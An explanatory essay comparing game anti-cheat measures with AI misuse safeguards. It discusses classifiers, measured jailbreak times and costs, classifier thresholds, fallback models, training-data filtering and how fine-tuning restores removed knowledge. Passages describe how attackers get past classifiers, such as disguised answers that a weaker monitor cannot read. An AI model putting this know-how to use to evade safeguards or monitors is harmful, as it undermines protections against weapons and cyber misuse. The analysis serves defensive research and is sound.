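Players objected to Vanguard as soon as Riot introduced it, because a driver that always runs and can read everything is close to what a hacker would want to install. In *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, Dorner and Klausner (2024) compared anti-cheats with rootkits, which are malware that hides deep in a computer and gives an attacker control of it. They listed seven typical rootkit properties, such as starting before the operating system, evading inspection, sending data out and being hard to remove. They gave each anti-cheat one point per property and called it rootkit-like if it scored four or more. Vanguard and FACEIT, which protects matches on a popular *Counter-Strike* platform, met that definition, while BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat did not.

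The score measures how intrusive the software is, not whether its maker means harm. Some of the properties also make an anti-cheat effective. Dorner and Klausner describe BattlEye as relatively easy to get around and FACEIT as exceedingly difficult, so players who want a less intrusive anti-cheat may face more cheaters.

Privacy law may limit what anti-cheat software can inspect. Alangari and Alharbi cite a legal analysis by Greidanus, who argues that scanning other programs or taking screenshots goes beyond what is "strictly necessary" under the EU's ePrivacy rules, so the company would need the player's informed consent. Greidanus found that most games' policies mention their anti-cheat only vaguely, which makes it doubtful that players have given that consent.

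The security risk is clearest in how Vanguard sets its trap. It has to alter core functions of the Windows kernel. Windows normally crashes the computer when it detects such changes, so Vanguard disables those checks. Players exchange some of Microsoft's protection for Riot's, and a serious flaw in Vanguard could expose millions of computers. Riot answered the original objections with the bounty of up to $100,000 for such flaws. Collins and colleagues, who took the software apart, are not very worried about the risk. They think a computer is almost never as secure as when it is running a game like *Fortnite*, because the anti-cheat looks for hostile kernel code that other security software might miss.

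Running anti-cheat deeper in the system also causes crashes, since it has to work with every processor and version of Windows. In 2026, EA traced an increase in crashes to a conflict between its anti-cheat, some processors' built-in code and a preview version of Windows. It worked with Microsoft and Intel on a fix and told players to install the updates.

Some people can't play at all. A few weeks after the launch of *Battlefield 6*, 1.5% of its PC players still couldn't turn on Secure Boot. The strict TPM check affected another 1.24% of active accounts. EA says that most of these were cheating or faking compliance, so fewer than 0.62% of active accounts could have belonged to honest players who were locked out. EA gave the same 1.24% in July and at the end of August, so either weeks of warnings had persuaded hardly anyone to fix their computer or EA hadn't updated the figure. Linux users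 are excluded too, though EA is looking into anti-cheat for Linux, according to Gerke in *Windows verliert Alleinstellungsmerkmal*.

EA has also banned some programs and devices that change what a player's buttons do, because cheaters used them to automate their aim. Some disabled players relied on these tools. EA suggests supported alternatives, including Microsoft's and Sony's accessible controllers.

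### Looking inside the model

AI companies have moved their safeguards deeper too, from the prompt to the answer and then to the model's internal activity. A classifier that reads only the prompt is fairly easy to mislead, since an attacker can phrase a harmful request in many harmless-looking ways. Reading the answer helps, because the answer has to contain something useful to the attacker. But the attacker can ask the model to disguise its answer. UK AISI warns that a capable model might talk to an attacker in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

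A classifier that reads activations should be harder to fool in this way. If the model can decode a disguised request well enough to answer it, some trace of the real meaning probably appears in its internal activity. Anti-cheat software made a similar change when it went from checking a cheat's files to watching what happens in memory. OpenAI added activation classifiers to its cybersecurity safeguards with GPT-5.6 and improved their coverage of the jailbreaks found by its automated search.

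In February 2026, AISI published an automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers and GPT-5's input classifier for a few hundred dollars each.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. The increase from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra means that the share of cybersecurity jailbreaks getting past the model fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a fivefold drop. How much this helps depends on the other layers:

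*share of attacks that succeed = share that get past the model × share of those that get past the classifiers*

Suppose the classifiers miss 10% of the jailbreaks that work on GPT-5.6 Sol. Then 4.1% of all attempts succeed. If they also miss 10% of the ones that work on Astra, only 0.85% succeed. But the jailbreaks that still work on Astra may be the cleverest ones, which are also the hardest for the classifiers to catch. If the classifiers miss half of those, 4.25% of attempts succeed, so Astra's better refusals haven't lowered the overall success rate. Adding layers therefore makes attacks harder only to the extent that the layers fail on different attacks.

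The reward for a successful jailbreak has also risen. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A criminal who would have given up on jailbreaking a weaker model after a day might spend a month on Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

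Those protections also get in the way of ordinary users. OpenAI warned before the release that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It plans to reduce these interruptions over time.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A wide safety margin also makes a classifier harder to beat. Classifiers typically give each request a score and block it if the score is above some threshold, so a wider margin means a lower threshold. A jailbreak has to disguise a harmful request well enough to bring its score below the threshold:

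*reduction the attacker needs = score of the harmful request − threshold*

In an invented example, a classifier gives a plainly harmful request a score of 90. A jailbreak has to lower that score by 20 points if the blocking threshold is 70, and by 60 points if it is 30. But at a threshold of 30, the classifier also blocks an ordinary medical question that scores 40.

Anthropic chose a very wide margin for biology when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, blocking almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon substantial help that they couldn't get elsewhere. Harmful requests can also look just like good ones. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the same pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

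The alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. With the wide margin, people could use Fable 5 immediately for other subjects, while biology questions went to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would annoy doctors, students and biologists.

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked a range of experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now explain lab results, discuss symptoms and help with biology lessons. It still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers can't use it for much of their work.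 Anthropic is developing a separate program for verified scientists.

Whether this made the classifier easier to beat depends on how it was done. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 30 to 50 would let the medical question through, but the attacker would then need to lower a harmful request's score by 20 fewer points. Training the classifier to give the medical question a score of 10 would let it through without making attacks easier. Anthropic seems to have done some of each. It says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones (those that could serve good or harmful purposes), but its diagram shows a smaller margin. It checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but did not report how long a jailbreak takes before and after the change.

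EA and Anthropic moved in opposite directions. To protect honest players, EA began by allowing exceptions to its TPM requirement, and by late May cheat developers were exploiting them on a large scale. Anthropic began by blocking nearly everything and relaxed its restrictions later. Starting strict is hard on legitimate users, but it doesn't give attackers months to build a business on the exceptions.

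### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best measurement of deeper AI safeguards comes from two tests that AISI ran on leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer requests related to biological weapons. Jailbreaking the first model took 10 minutes, because a publicly known technique worked. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI reports this as a roughly 40-fold increase. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

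The ratio depends heavily on the 10-minute figure, and would have been about 20 if the expert had taken 20 minutes to find the public technique. It also comes from a single pair of models. At the expert rate of $200 an hour assumed earlier, the price of a jailbreak rose from $33 to about $1,400, which a serious criminal could still easily afford.

The more important change was the skill required. Anyone who could search the internet might have used the first jailbreak. The second needed a specialist, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours. AISI tested whether the models complied with the requests, but not whether their answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

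AISI links the progress to several changes that companies made at about the same time. They trained models more carefully to refuse, added classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. Patching therefore accounts for some of the progress.

### Why depth outlasted patches

A patch usually leaves the attacker's method intact. Deeper defences remove something that many bypasses rely on, such as easy access to the kernel or a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website. Attackers then need a replacement, which might be an unlisted flawed driver, a $6,000 device or a day of expert work.

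The record in games partly supports this. *Valorant* cheats were still expensive and unreliable three years after Vanguard appeared, but Riot was also banning cheaters and updating its detections throughout, so Vanguard's position in the computer can't fully explain the result.

A deeper defence makes an attack only as hard as the easiest route still open, so it can fail nearly as fast as a patch. In *Battlefield 6*, for example, the May 2026 detections lost most of their effect within two weeks because faking TPM compliance was still easy.

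### Why the gains stayed in biology

The 40-fold increase applies to biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that the progress isn't universal. Experts often found jailbreaks for the same model much faster when the requests weren't about biology.

One reason is that companies train some classifiers for a single subject. A classifier for questions about pathogens will not detect a request for malware. Refusal training can also leave gaps. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

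Another reason is that relatively few honest users need detailed help with virology, so Anthropic could block almost all biology for two months and still have a useful product. It couldn't have done the same with programming. Defensive security work also looks a lot like an attack, because both involve searching a program for flaws. A margin as wide as the one for biology would block many of the people who keep software safe.

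The differences between companies are just as large. In AISI's tests, some recent models fell to basic jailbreaks that were already widely available, while others took specialists many hours to break. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI found that models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

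Anti-cheat varies in the same way even when games use the same product. Three of the games that Collins and colleagues tested used Easy Anti-Cheat, and those games ranked second, fifth and seventh. Each developer had configured Easy Anti-Cheat differently, and *Fortnite*, which ranked highest of the three, also ran BattlEye.

Open-weight models have gained the least from deeper defences. Users can remove the refusal training from a downloaded model with little effort and switch off any classifiers that came with it. The developer can't patch a jailbreak on a computer it doesn't control. AISI's experts broke these models about as quickly as they broke the worst-defended hosted ones.

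## Removing what the attacker wants to reach

Kernel drivers guard information that is still in the player's computer, such as an enemy's position, and activation classifiers guard dangerous abilities that are still in the model. If the company can remove what the attacker wants, a successful bypass gets the attacker very little, even if nobody detects it. Game companies do this by keeping decisions and information on the server. AI companies have begun to do it too, though some of their methods remove much less than others.

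### Server authority

An authoritative server works out the results itself and ignores any claim from a client that contradicts them.

Alangari and Alharbi's review describes a small experiment by Lehtonen, who built a number-guessing game in two versions. In the first, the client reported who had won a battle, so a cheater could win by altering or resending a single message. In the second, the server recalculated every result, so doing this had no effect. Lehtonen gives server-side recalculation the top score of 4 for resistance to tampering, compared with 3 for a kernel-level driver and 1 for searching for known cheats. The scores are one person's judgment, but the order makes sense because a seller can rewrite a cheat to avoid being recognised, but can't get the server to accept a false result that way.

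The drawback is that the server has to simulate or check everything players do. Alangari and Alharbi note that this can add delay in fast games if the company doesn't provide enough computing power.

### Fog of war in *Valorant*

An authoritative server can still send too much information, because a wallhack can show any enemy position the server has sent. If the server didn't send the positions of hidden enemies, a wallhack couldn't show them.

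Riot already did this in *League of Legends*, under the name "fog of war". Chamberlain then built a version for *Valorant*, which was harder because players in a shooter look through doorways and over ledges in three dimensions.

Each time the server prepares an update, it checks which characters, weapons and other objects each player could see, and sends the latest state of those objects. It stops sending updates about the rest and tells the client to hide them, because their last known positions will soon be wrong. When an object comes back into view, the server sends whatever the client has missed.

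Chamberlain's prototype tested visibility by drawing a line from the player's camera to the middle of the enemy. This failed when a door or ledge covered the enemy's middle but left another part showing. Chamberlain then tried ten lines, eight of them to the corners of a box around the enemy. This worked better but still missed some visible enemies, and each update took the server twice as long as before. A ten-player match needed more than 350 of these ten-line checks per update, at 128 updates a second, or nearly 450,000 lines a second.

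Riot's finished system divides the map into small cells and calculates in advance which cells are visible from which others. During a match, the server only has to look up the player's cell and the enemy's cell in a table. If any part of one is visible from any part of the other, the enemy counts as visible. Fog of war now takes up less than 2% of the server's time, down from 50% in the prototype. In the bachelor's thesis *The Battle Against Cheating*, Hossain (2025) warns that withholding hidden positions can overload a server and make the game lag. Riot's prototype had this problem, but the finished system does not.

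The server also has to allow for network delay. If it waited until an enemy had stepped around a corner, the enemy would pop into view late. It therefore stretches the box around a moving enemy:

*extra distance = enemy's speed × look-ahead time*

The look-ahead time is longer than the expected network delay. In a made-up example, if an enemy runs at 6 meters a second and the look-ahead is 0.15 seconds, the server starts sending the enemy's position when the enemy is still 0.9 meters short of the corner.

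So a wallhack still shows something, but in this example it gives the cheater 0.15 seconds of warning, which is shorter than most people's reaction time. The cells could leak more, because an enemy standing still behind a wall will show up for as long as any part of their cell is visible from any part of the cheater's. The server also keeps treating an enemy as visible for a short time after they disappear. Sound seems to be another leak, since Chamberlain found a bug in which an inaudible, endlessly repeating sound made the server reveal one character far more often than the others.

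Chamberlain reports that fog of war drastically reduces how long enemy positions are available to players, but gives no figure. Riot could also shrink these allowances as it learns more about players' network delays.

Adding fog of war to an older game would be difficult. In *Valorant*, a player who came around a corner might see an enemy standing idle who was defusing the bomb, because the client had never received the message that started the animation. Many features had bugs like this, so Riot built a common system that restarts such effects at the right point. Chamberlain thinks this was possible only because fog of war came so early in the game's development.

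BlackMirror, a research system that Alangari and Alharbi also describe, does the visibility check on the player's own computer, in a protected part of the processor that other programs can't read. Standard wallhacks failed against it in *Quake II*, a much older and simpler game than *Valorant*.

These measures do very little to stop aimbots. The server has to send the positions of visible enemies so that honest players can see them, and an aimbot needs nothing else. Fog of war only stops an aimbot from lining up a shot through a wall well before the enemy appears.

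*Valorant* has had both fog of war and Vanguard since 2020, so we can't tell how much fog of war contributed to the high price of its cheats. The case for fog of war rests mainly on how it works. A wallhack can't display a position that never reached the computer, even if Vanguard fails to detect the wallhack.

### Handing risky requests to a weaker model

The shallowest AI defence changes which model answers. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists the flagged subjects as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. According to Anthropic, the switch happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. An honest user who triggers a classifier by accident still gets an answer, which makes a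 wide safety margin easier to tolerate.

The fallback protects against misuse only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task. Axios reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Opus 4.8 could still write the exploit demonstration from the Amazon report, but The Decoder notes that even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write it, so this isn't a serious failure. Anthropic will have to check this again whenever it replaces Opus 4.8 with a stronger fallback.

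Users see a notice when the system diverts their request. Honest users deserve to know why the answer may be worse, but attackers who see the notice also learn immediately that their attempt has failed.

The larger weakness is that the fallback applies only to requests the classifiers catch. A jailbreak that gets past them still has access to Fable 5's full capabilities.

### One model in two versions

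Anthropic keeps the strongest cybersecurity help for Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model. To decide what the public version should do, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
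| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

The second group is the reason for having two versions. Security professionals do this work every day, and they differ from criminals in who they are and whether they have permission, which a classifier can't determine from a prompt. Anthropic can give vetted professionals Mythos 5 without giving everybody the same help.

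But the split doesn't remove the ability from the public version. Fable 5 is like a game client that has received every enemy's position but doesn't draw them. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a universal cybersecurity jailbreak for Fable 5 would give an attacker much of what Mythos 5 offers.

A real split would require the public model to lack the ability. A company could train a separate model for each group of users, leaving different material out of each, but five versions would need five expensive training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to produce all five from one run.

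The GRAM method adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the network does so only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. A company can switch the module on for trusted users and remove it for everyone else.

Roland and colleagues tried this on a model with 800 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing modules worked about as well as training five separately filtered models, and took a fifth of the computation. GRAM also worked better when labels were poor. When half the training data had no labels, a filtered model still learned the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does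 after 85% of its training. With GRAM, the figure was 60%.

The largest model they trained had 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Companies can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. They usually do this by training the model further to damage what it knows about a subject. This tends to hide the knowledge more than erase it. Anyone who has the model's files can quickly bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning the model, which means training it some more on chosen text.

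Filtering avoids this problem by removing the dangerous text before training begins. In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They listed key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their strict filter dropped every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the total. In a looser version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

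The researchers then asked the models about weapons-related biology, using questions that weren't dangerous in themselves. When the models had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one.

Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing kind of text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to defeat one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

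Researchers have since made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

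In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and trained the model to do worse on some of the removed documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on biology models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text.

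| Experiment | Largest model | What the researchers removed | Resistance to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Documents on weapons-related biology | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Proteins from viruses | $47 to $79 of computing |
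| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical documents, with active suppression | 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million after filtering alone |

The token counts aren't comparable between rows because the models and recovery tests differ. But restoring the knowledge is cheap in every case where we can estimate the cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing. The 20-fold improvement in *DETER* is impressive, but 2 million tokens is only about as much text as 15 or 20 novels.

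O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't much, but they argue that the attacker's main difficulty would be finding the right text. The dataset they used was fairly harmless, and it cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions. Truly dangerous material might be harder to collect. Maiwald and colleagues' estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. But nobody knows how good the data would need to be, so the $200,000 is only a rough guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

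### What filtering leaves behind

Useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains that a developer must therefore either leave some dangerous text in the training data or remove text that the model needs for other things. In *DETER*, suppressing medicine also made the model worse at biology, though the damage was much smaller than in medicine itself. The experiments could suppress all of medicine because it was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but a company that wants doctors as customers can't do that.

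Cybersecurity is harder still, because finding a flaw in a program depends largely on understanding programs, and a company can't filter that understanding out of a coding model. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at finding bugs. Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to separate two abilities that overlap heavily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

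An attacker can also supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of research papers, then gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well with these passages. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

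O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model combines dozens of papers and works out why an experiment failed. In biology, OpenAI worries most about that kind of repeated troubleshooting.

A company that hosts its model has some control over what the model can look up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database that the model may consult only for trusted users. This would closely resemble fog of war, since the information would stay on the server until an entitled user needed it. Attackers could still paste in papers of their own.

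Finally, a capable model may be able to work out what the filter removed. Filters always miss something, and a model can learn from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from stray phrases in English documents. A model might also fill gaps through general reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The test wasn't about filtering, so it can't settle whether reasoning can make up for removed data.

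The experiments so far suggest the opposite, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. But the largest models tested had only a few billion parameters, and the experiments mostly measured what models had learned, not what they could work out. The results may not hold for a frontier model that reasons about a problem for hours.

### When a bypass reaches less

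Patching and deeper safeguards try to make a bypass harder to find or quicker to fail. Removal reduces what the bypass is worth:

*cost per useful answer = cost of the bypass ÷ useful answers it unlocks*

Suppose a jailbreak costs $1,200 in expert time and unlocks 100 useful answers, or $12 per answer. If the company removes most of the relevant knowledge from the model and the same jailbreak then unlocks only five, each answer costs $240, even though the jailbreak is no harder to find.

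If a model has no useful answers left to give, skill at jailbreaking stops mattering. The attacker needs something else, such as a collection of specialist papers or a different model. This is why removal can outlast a patch. Riot's server can keep withholding positions without a new signature each week, and a model trained on filtered data still lacks the removed knowledge when no analysts are working on it.

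Fable 5's fallback and its split from Mythos 5 don't remove what the attacker wants to reach, because the full ability is still there behind the classifiers. Filtering the training data can remove it from a hosted model, at least for specialised facts, because a jailbreaker normally can't retrain a model on the company's computers.

For an open-weight model, the gain is much smaller than even the $100 estimate suggests, because one person can restore the missing knowledge and upload the result for everyone else to use for free.

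## Bans, identity checks and delayed punishment

When fog of war defeats a wallhack, the cheater has wasted a subscription to the cheat but can try something else the next day. A ban makes failure more expensive, because the cheater also has to replace an account, and sometimes a phone number or part of a computer. Collins and colleagues describe banning as a secondary goal of anti-cheat, after protecting the game's memory. Banning may matter more to AI companies, since a jailbreaker usually fails many times before finding a prompt that works.

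### The price of starting again

A banned player loses the account, along with its rank and any items bought for it. How much this adds to the cost of cheating depends on how soon the next ban comes and what a replacement costs:

*monthly cost of cheating = cheat subscription + price of a new account ÷ months until the next ban*

If a cheat subscription costs $30 a month and the cheater is banned every two months, buying new copies of a $70 game adds $35 a month and more than doubles the cost of cheating. When the game is free, a new account may need only an email address, and the ban then adds almost nothing.

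Makers of free games therefore often ask for a phone number. Valve has required a unique number for ranked *Dota 2* matches since 2017, and *Overwatch 2* requires a new one from banned players who want to return. But SIM farms, businesses that run thousands of SIM cards, will receive the verification message for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 with a US number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. Japanese numbers are expensive because of the country's SIM prices and photo ID rules. Sellers hold some of their largest stocks for Steam, Valve's game store.

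In the example above, a US number would add 13 cents a month. The real cost is somewhat higher because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% of the time with another. If both charged $0.26, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number, because many platforms now block virtual numbers, while a number from a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's.

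Companies can also make a banned account slow to replace. *Dota 2* requires 100 hours of play on a new account before it can enter ranked matches. Few banned cheaters want to repeat those hours, so they have a reason to buy or steal an account that already has them. Bans can therefore also harm honest players, whose accounts become targets for theft. Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, warned in its *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Progress Report* (2022) that cheaters were looking for fresh accounts as it closed down the illicit account market, and urged players to turn on two-factor authentication.

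A hardware ban blocks the computer as well as the account. The anti-cheat reads identifiers such as the serial numbers of the disk and motherboard, and refuses new accounts on a machine whose identifiers match a banned one. Cheat sellers responded with "spoofers", programs that make a computer report different identifiers. A cheater can rent a spoofer instead of buying a new motherboard. The TPM chip that *Battlefield 6* requires is a better identifier because it holds a unique key that software can't easily change. Still, many cheat developers faked TPM compliance in May 2026, so a company can't simply trust what a computer reports about its chip. Hardware bans can also hit the wrong person, such as a sibling who shares the computer or someone who buys a banned motherboard second-hand.

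Trust scores are a milder penalty and don't require proof of cheating. Valve introduced Trust Factor for *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* in 2017. It matches players who have similar scores, based on factors such as how long they have played, how often others report them and how much they play other games. Suspected cheaters can keep playing, but mostly with each other. Valve doesn't show players their scores, which makes the system harder to manipulate but prevents honest players with bad scores from finding out why. Trust Factor also makes old accounts with a clean history more valuable to cheaters.

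### How many cheaters try again

Evidence on repeat cheating is scarce. The best figure comes from Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023), which describes a new detection for hardware devices that give players an unfair advantage. Use of the devices fell by 59% in the detection's first two weeks, and 57% of the users it detected didn't use a device again.

The true rate of repeat cheating was probably higher. Two weeks is short, and a player who switched to something Activision couldn't detect would have counted as reformed. Activision also says that cheat makers began looking for ways around the detection as soon as it was announced. But Activision's penalties started with warnings, and a permanent ban might have deterred more people. The 43% is mainly evidence that a large minority will keep cheating even when they know the company is watching.

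Ban totals don't help much here. Activision announced more than 180,000 new bans across *Warzone* and *Vanguard* in a 2022 report, but a cheater banned on ten accounts would count ten times.

### Why companies wait before banning

An instant ban helps a cheat's developer work out what was detected. If the developer changes one part of the cheat and the test account is banned within the hour, that change probably triggered the ban. If the ban comes six weeks and a dozen updates later, any of the changes could have triggered it. Companies therefore often save up their detections and ban everyone at once in a ban wave. A wave also leaves the seller with hundreds of angry customers at once and no knowledge of what went wrong.

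Valve combined delayed bans with a trap in *Dota 2*. Some cheats read data that the game keeps on the player's computer but doesn't show. According to PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap before banning them*, Valve released a patch that added data these cheats could read but the game never would in normal play, then recorded which accounts read it. In February 2023, Valve permanently banned more than 40,000 of those accounts in one day.

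The trap provided unusually good evidence of cheating because normal play did not involve accessing the hidden data. Valve had "extremely high confidence" that every ban was deserved. A signature, by contrast, can match something innocent, as PunkBuster's did in 2008.

Valve also publicised the trap to make an example of the cheaters, though this warned cheat developers to look out for the next one. It said it would also ban professional players from its competitions if they were caught cheating. Valve expected people to develop new exploits anyway. The trap removed many accounts, but nothing suggests that it made the next cheat much harder to build.

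### What other players lose in the meantime

While bans are delayed, honest players keep meeting cheaters. Inquirer Esports' *Valve bans over 40,000 Dota 2 cheaters* (2023) quotes Valve as saying that the banned accounts had been cheating "over the last few weeks". If 40,000 accounts each played one match a day for three weeks, with nine other people in every match, players could have met a cheater up to 7.6 million times. Some of those weeks may have passed before Valve set the trap, so the delay itself may have caused fewer of these encounters.

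Waiting three weeks to ban a group of cheaters makes up for the extra cheating it allows only if the ban wave keeps them out at least three weeks longer than instant bans would have. That is plausible if instant bans would have let the cheat's developer repair it within days, but much less plausible if most of the cheaters buy a new account the same evening.

While Activision collects data on a detected cheat, it tries to reduce the harm by weakening the cheater with measures it calls mitigations. Damage Shield makes the cheater's shots do very little damage. Cloaking makes honest players invisible and inaudible to the cheater, and Disarm takes away the cheater's weapons, including their fists. Activision then bans the account. Valve has tried something similar in its shooter *Deadlock*. Cpt.Jank's *Valve Addresses Rampant Cheaters in Deadlock With Unorthodox 'Frog Anti-Cheat'* reports that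 the game's anti-cheat can turn a cheater into a frog until the match ends.

These mitigations are popular and funny, but they don't stay secret for long. Activision concedes that a cheater who hits Damage Shield eventually realises what has happened, and a player who can't throw a punch will realise sooner. Cheaters still don't learn what exposed the cheat, so mitigations keep part of the advantage of a delayed ban while protecting opponents immediately.

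A later measure, Hallucinations, creates a decoy that copies the movements of a real player in the match and carries the same kind of data, so cheat software treats it as a person. Activision uses decoys to confuse cheaters it has already identified and to test suspects. In a test, it places a decoy near the suspect where only a cheat would reveal it, so a suspect who reacts is cheating. An honest suspect never notices the decoy, which makes this a far better test than reducing someone's damage to see whether they complain.

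Another Activision mitigation, Quicksand, slowed cheaters down and sometimes scrambled their controls. Activision dropped it because the slow-moving cheaters distracted other players.

We can't tell how much the mitigations reduce cheating. Activision found that players reported fewer cheaters while mitigations were active, but it accepts that ban waves could have caused the drop. It also says its systems caught three cheaters in *Modern Warfare II* before they could affect other players for every one that players reported, but that ratio leaves out cheaters whom nobody reported and Activision didn't detect.

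### The arithmetic of a ban

A similar calculation shows how much bans add to the cost of a jailbreak. OpenAI expects frequent refusals or bans to cause real difficulty for someone who needs repeated help with a biological weapon. Suppose that each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability *q*, gets the account banned with probability *b*, and otherwise fails without consequences. After a harmless failure, the attacker is back where they started. The chance *P* that an account succeeds before it is banned is therefore

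*P = q + (1 − q − b) × P*

which simplifies to

*P = q ÷ (q + b)*

If *q* is 1% and *b* is 5%, *P* is one in six. The attacker will need about six accounts for each success. In general,

*accounts per success = 1 + b ÷ q*

The attacker also needs 100 attempts on average, the same as without bans. Bans only add the price of the accounts, so their effect depends on that price. The table assumes that the 100 attempts cost $1,200 in expert time, the same as the six-hour jailbreak in the earlier example. The phone prices are Cambridge's averages for online platforms in general, and the prices of the subscription and the false identity are invented.

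| What the attacker needs for each account | Price of one | Price of six | Total with expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British phone number | $0.10 | $0.60 | $1,200.60 |
| A Japanese phone number | $4.93 | $29.58 | $1,229.58 |
| A $20 subscription | $20 | $120 | $1,320 |
| A false identity that passes a document check | $1,000 | $6,000 | $7,200 |

At these phone number prices, a ban costs an expert almost nothing, and better detection hardly changes that. If *b* rises from 5% to 20%, the attacker needs 21 accounts instead of six, and British phone numbers for all 21 cost $2.10.

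Bans do far more against attackers with a low chance of success. A novice whose attempts work once in a thousand would need 51 accounts on average, while an expert who succeeds 10% of the time would need only 1.5. An automated search that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts would need about 5,000 accounts, which would cost $500 if each required only a British phone number but $100,000 if each required a $20 subscription. A company that makes accounts moderately expensive could therefore price out crude automated attacks, but it would barely hinder the best jailbreakers.

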